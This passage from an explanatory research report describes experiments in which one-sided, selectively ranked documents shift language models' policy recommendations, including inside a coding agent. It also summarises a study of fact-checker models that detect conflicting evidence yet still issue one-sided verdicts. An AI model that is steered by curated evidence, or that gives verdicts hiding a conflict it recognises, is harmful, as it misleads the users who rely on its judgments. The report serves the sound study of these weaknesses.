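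Usman then put six decisions about office policy to seven open-weight models and scored each answer from 0 (office) to 2 (remote). The effect of choosing one-sided posts varied widely. In Granite 4, the choice of 45 posts moved the recommendation on where staff should work by a full point, but LFM2.5's barely moved. The effect of five posts was a good guide to the effect of 45 others. Across 18 combinations of model and decision, the five-post test identified 9 of the 13 that the longer sets moved substantially, with no false alarms. Developers could use it as a quick first check, but passing it doesn't guarantee that a model is safe.

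These experiments don't by themselves show that a model made a mistake, because the model didn't know how the posts had been chosen, and an agent that takes them for a fair sample of the arguments has some reason to be swayed. The experiments also change the content of the evidence. The comparison closest to the ideal design kept the 45 documents the same and added a warning that an untrusted ranking system had selected them and might have favoured one side. Without the warning, choosing the opposite set of documents moved the average recommendation by about 0.6 points. The warning reduced this shift by 0.025 points, which could easily be chance. It reduced the shift somewhat for OLMo 3 and slightly increased it for a few models.

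It is unclear how much a model should respond to such a warning, because questions about office policy have no exact posterior. The warning also told the model to assess each claim on its merits, but a model that did so would still have read mostly one side's claims. However, the result does show that telling a model about selection does not reliably protect it.

Usman also tested three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) inside OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. None of the 18 effects of the 45-document sets was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. But the largest effect was 0.4 points, and each condition had only 20 repetitions, so the agents may still have been somewhat susceptible. Usman says these results don't prove robustness. They also don't show whether any resistance came from the model or the software around it. He didn't test these agents with the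 warning.

### Recognizing a conflict and choosing a side anyway

A model can also detect a problem with the evidence and fail to act on it. For example, the models that gave weight to impossible statistics could spot them when checking a claim on its own. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) reports the same failure in models acting as fact-checkers.

The fact-checkers read a claim and the evidence about it, then chose among four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough evidence. One claim was that face masks cause an oxygen shortage. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but indicated a possible problem for lung patients who wear certain masks for a long time. A panel of three models classified the claim as refuted, with 96% confidence.

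On 150 claims that the data set labels as having conflicting evidence, the panel took a side 18.7% of the time. Four other recent models, two proprietary and two open-weight, did so on 21.3% to 48.0% of them. The instructions explained when to use the "conflicting" verdict, gave examples and ruled out picking a side in such cases.

Xu then asked the models in a fresh conversation whether the evidence was substantially two-sided. Two of them answered reliably enough to interpret. They answered "yes" for about two thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly taken a side, compared with under 12% of those on which they had correctly taken one. In most of their errors, they could recognize the conflict when asked, but their verdicts did not reflect it.

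The models may be generally reluctant to withhold a verdict, whether or not the evidence conflicts. They also took sides at similar rates when the right verdict was "not enough evidence". The exact rates are uncertain because Xu relied on the data set's labels and had no independent check of which claims had conflicting evidence.
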